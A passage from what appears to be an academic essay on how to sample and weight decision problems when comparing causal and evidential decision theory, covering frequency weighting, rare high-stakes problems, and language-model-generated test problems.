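There are reports of policy-dependence on the road and laboratory measurements of it, but neither gives n, m or Δ for the mixed score. Bell and colleagues expect most real situations to be only partly Newcomb-like, since most of a car's surroundings respond to its actions, not its policy.

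### Drawing a sample of decisions

The most direct method would be to record people's decisions at random times and have judges classify them. The judges would need to know who had predicted each decision and on what basis, which the person deciding may not know. The tester would also have to define the class of decisions she is sampling from. Kahneman and Tversky's doubt about baseball questions applies more strongly here, because there is no list of decisions as there was of West German cities. A drive to work could count as one decision or as several hundred.

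The way people decide can also affect which decisions they face. Suppose a lender is good at judging character and lends without security only to those she expects to repay. People whose theory tells them to keep the money never get a loan, so they never have to decide whether to repay one. A survey of their decisions would miss the loans they were refused. To include these, the tester has to start the sample when the lender meets an applicant.

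Even a representative sample reflects only the world it came from. Koriat (2018) warns that such a sample can mislead when "reality itself might be biased" on the question under study. If predictors are rare today, a representative sample of today's decisions might favour CDT. That result would be useful today, but it would be little evidence about which theory does better among agents who can predict one another.

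### Weighting by frequency and importance

A tester can instead start with a list of problems and give each one a weight. Bullock and Todd describe students who have job offers from two universities and ask a professor which to accept. One professor gives the right answer for 80 per cent of all possible pairs of universities, and a colleague does so for 70 per cent. The students may still do better by asking the colleague if the first professor's mistakes involve the universities that come up most often.

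For example, suppose there are 100 possible pairs, 60 per cent of the students' questions are about 20 of them, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 80. If the first professor is wrong about only those 20, he answers 40 per cent of the questions correctly. If his colleague is right about all 20 but wrong about 30 of the others, she answers 85 per cent correctly.

Bullock and Todd used the German cities to test how the frequency of different pairs affects the rules' scores, making some pairs appear up to 100 times as often as others. They fitted four rules, including take-the-best and multiple regression, to each new environment. All four scored higher when large cities or cities of very different sizes came up more often, and lower when small cities or cities of similar size did. The ranking of the rules hardly changed, because pairs that were harder for one rule tended to be harder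 for the others. We can't expect the same stability when ranking CDT and EDT, because the problems that favour one count against the other.

Test problems need a separate weight for importance. The mixed score already includes importance through x, z and s, but a tester who uses typical values for these can miss a rare problem with very high stakes. With Δ = 0.5 and x = 1, one Newcomb-like problem with z = 10,000 adds as much to EDT's lead as 102 problems with z = 100. If such a problem occurs once in a million decisions, a sample of 10,000 decisions will almost certainly not contain it.

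### Ready-made problems and generated ones

Existing collections of Newcomb-like problems are easier to obtain than a representative sample. Written questions can test whether a person or a language model understands what CDT and EDT recommend, and which it tends to follow. These questions usually state how accurate the predictor is, which someone outside a test would have to find out. Alexander and colleagues' 25 environments can show how a learner copes with many kinds of policy-dependence, but they gave each environment a weight of 1/25, which is not an estimate of how often similar situations occur. Adding more problems of the same sort would make either collection more varied but not more representative.

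A newer method uses a language model to write the problems. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) used one to generate about 10,000 tasks on learning a numerical relationship and about 10,000 on learning to sort things into categories. The model first generated a realistic task, such as predicting a person's weight from the calories they eat, or whether a food is healthy from its sodium, fat and protein. It then generated examples with the correct answers.

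The researchers compared the statistics of these tasks with those of real datasets. About 75 per cent of the numerical relationships were straight lines, most of them rising, and the category tasks resembled real ones in their noisiness and in how few features mattered. The researchers then trained neural networks on the generated tasks. Across 15 experiments, the networks predicted people's responses better than several established psychological models did. This is evidence that the tasks resemble problems people have learned to solve, but it is indirect, because a network could also predict people well for other reasons.

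A tester could ask a language model for decisions that people, firms or programs face, including who tries to predict them. This would give her a wide range of problems with little effort, and she wouldn't have to pick each one because CDT and EDT disagree on it. But the model has learned from what people write, and people write about Newcomb's problem far more often than they face it, so the sample may include too many problems like it. Jagadish and colleagues could check their tasks against real data sets, but the tester has no count of real predictors to check hers against.

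The generated tasks also have correct answers that are the same for every learner. A task with a predictor needs a rule for how the predictor responds to each policy. If the language model generates that rule, it also sets Δ. With the sums used above, changing Δ from 0.5 to 0.02 raises the number of Newcomb-like problems EDT needs for every 100 lesion-like ones from about 10 to 500.
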